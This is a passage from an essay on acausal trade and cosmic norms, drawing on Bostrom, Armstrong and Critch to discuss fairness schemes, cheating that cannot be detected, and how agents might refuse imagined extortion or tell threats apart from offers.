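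A weighted compromise cannot help when two equally common values are directly opposed, because any action that helps one harms the other as much. Norms do better, because opponents can at least agree to leave each other alone. Armstrong similarly expects that agents with opposed goals may be able to trade only restraint. Bostrom's argument is weakest if the opponents are members of the cosmic host. He suggests that a good cosmic citizen could then act like a neutral country in a war, supporting rules that both sides would prefer to continued fighting. He warns that a clumsy mediator can make things worse, and one who has never met either side is likely to be clumsy.

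### When nobody agrees on what is fair

Agents who know each other's values may still disagree about how much weight each should get. Suppose one civilisation has nine billion people and another has one billion. If each person counts equally, the larger civilisation gets nine tenths of the weight, but if each civilisation counts equally, it gets half. Bostrom lists further possibilities, including a vote for each unit of energy and extra votes for civilisations that came first. He says we shouldn't insist on the scheme we find fairest if the cosmic order uses another, but this advice is hard to follow without knowing which scheme it uses.

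Armstrong expects agents who accept the widest range of deals as fair to belong to the largest trading networks, though they will probably gain less from each partner. A flexible agent can therefore have many partners and still do badly. Simple norms, such as asking for consent, avoid some of this bargaining because no one has to calculate a share. But agents can also disagree about boundaries. If one civilisation claims only its own planet and another claims every star it might someday reach, both can agree to respect boundaries and still fight over the same star.

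### When nobody can tell who cheated

People on Earth who break an agreement risk losing their partners or their reputation, but an agent that neglects its side of an acausal bargain doesn't, because nobody will ever find out. In the two rooms, you never see your account, so you can't tell whether you have been cheated.

A defender of evidential cooperation can argue that agents who reason alike have a reason to do their full share even without the threat of punishment. If you look for excuses to do half of what the compromise requires, you should expect others like you to find the same excuses. But this argument doesn't restrain agents whose choices aren't linked to yours, and you can't exclude them from the benefits. If you preserve the record of life on your planet, for example, everyone who values such records gains, including those who give nothing.

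Not knowing what others want is a particular problem for norms. *What can we say about the cosmic host* defines norms as standards that persist because agents expect each other to comply, and that enforcement or mutual restraint keeps stable. Civilisations that meet can check each other's conduct at their borders, though perhaps not deep inside, but those that never meet cannot check it at all. A host that models its inhabitants could in principle reward compliance without seeing it, but as the discussion of unusual agents showed, its model of us may be only a guess about what is typical. Honest mistakes about what others want would also go undetected, so nobody would correct them.

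### Imagined threats

If a possible reward from an agent you can't observe is a reason to act, a possible punishment seems to be one too. You could imagine an occupant of the second room who will destroy ten of your units unless you pay, and then feel compelled to pay, although nobody has threatened you. Critch reports hearing that thinking about acausal trade has harmed some people's mental health. He blames how people have presented the subject, especially their focus on the worst possible trades, and argues that clear reasoning shows the supposed dangers to be unfounded.

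Armstrong notes that extortion works only against values with what he calls a negative side, meaning that a distant agent could make things worse by the standards of those values. A person who wants less suffering everywhere is vulnerable, because a distant agent could create more of it. Someone who cares only about events on Earth has nothing that a distant agent could damage.

There is a good argument for refusing to yield even if you are vulnerable. Suppose the occupant would lose 2 units by destroying ten of yours, but would gain 10 if you yielded and gave up one. If it thinks you will yield with probability *y*, it expects to gain 10*y* − 2(1 − *y*) by committing itself to the threat, which is positive only when *y* is above 1/6. So an occupant that can predict your choice will leave you alone if you are the sort of person who refuses. Someone who decides only after receiving a credible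 threat would rather lose one unit than ten, and this willingness makes the threat worth making.

The argument is stronger in one respect when the agent is unseen. It sends no message, so it can threaten you only by being disposed to punish you. If you would give in just because you imagined such an agent, it could get what it wants without having that disposition. If you would refuse, it would lose 2 units by punishing you and gain nothing. An agent that knows only statistics about your kind also couldn't tell whether you in particular had refused.

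The policy can still fail against an agent that punishes people for refusing even when it foresaw that they would. Suppose every occupant would threaten a person who yields, but only a fraction *f* would threaten and punish a person who refuses. You then lose 1 unit by yielding and an average of 10*f* units by refusing, so refusing is better when *f* is below one in ten. Alice faced the same kind of choice in the game of Chicken, where some drivers might dare regardless. Perhaps few agents would accept a loss to carry out threats that never work. As with No-mega, for any agent you imagine punishing refusal, you can imagine another that punishes yielding.

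### Telling a threat from an offer

To refuse threats but accept offers, you have to be able to tell them apart. A natural test is to ask how you would have fared if the other agent had ignored you. An offer gives you a chance to do better than that, while a threat is meant to make you do worse if you refuse.

Suppose you know that your account will hold ten units if you pay and none if you keep your unit. This could happen in two ways.

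| | Occupant ignores you | You pay | You keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer:** the account starts empty, and the occupant adds ten if you pay | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| **Threat:** the account starts with ten, and the occupant removes them unless you pay | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Paying has the same result in both rows, and so does keeping. The rows differ only in what would have happened if the occupant had ignored you, and you can't see the account to find out.

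Suppose the occupant can predict you perfectly and threatens only people who would yield. If you would pay, you end up with 9 whether you face an offer or a threat. If you would refuse, you end up with nothing when the occupant would have made an offer, but you keep all 10 when it would otherwise have threatened you. Refusing is therefore better only if the chance of facing a would-be threatener is above 90%. If the demand is for nine units, paying leaves you with 1, and refusing is better once that chance is above 10%. A small request may be worth accepting even if you suspect a threat, but an agent that knows you reason this way has an incentive to ask for as much as it can.

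The test also depends on what counts as being ignored. Critch would allow civilisations to refuse trade with those who break certain norms. If they had no earlier duty to trade, they are declining to make an offer, but if the other side had come to rely on the trade, the refusal could look like a threat.

Bostrom's prudential reasons for respecting the host's norms also face this difficulty. If the host treats compliant civilisations better than it would have treated them otherwise, compliance is a kind of trade. But if it harms non-compliant ones only because the prospect of harm makes civilisations comply, a civilisation following the policy of ignoring threats should disregard that prospect. *What can we say about the cosmic host* calls a rule domination, not a norm, when it holds only because a stronger party can impose it at negligible loss to itself. Such a party is also the hardest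 to deter by refusing, since it loses almost nothing by carrying out its threats.
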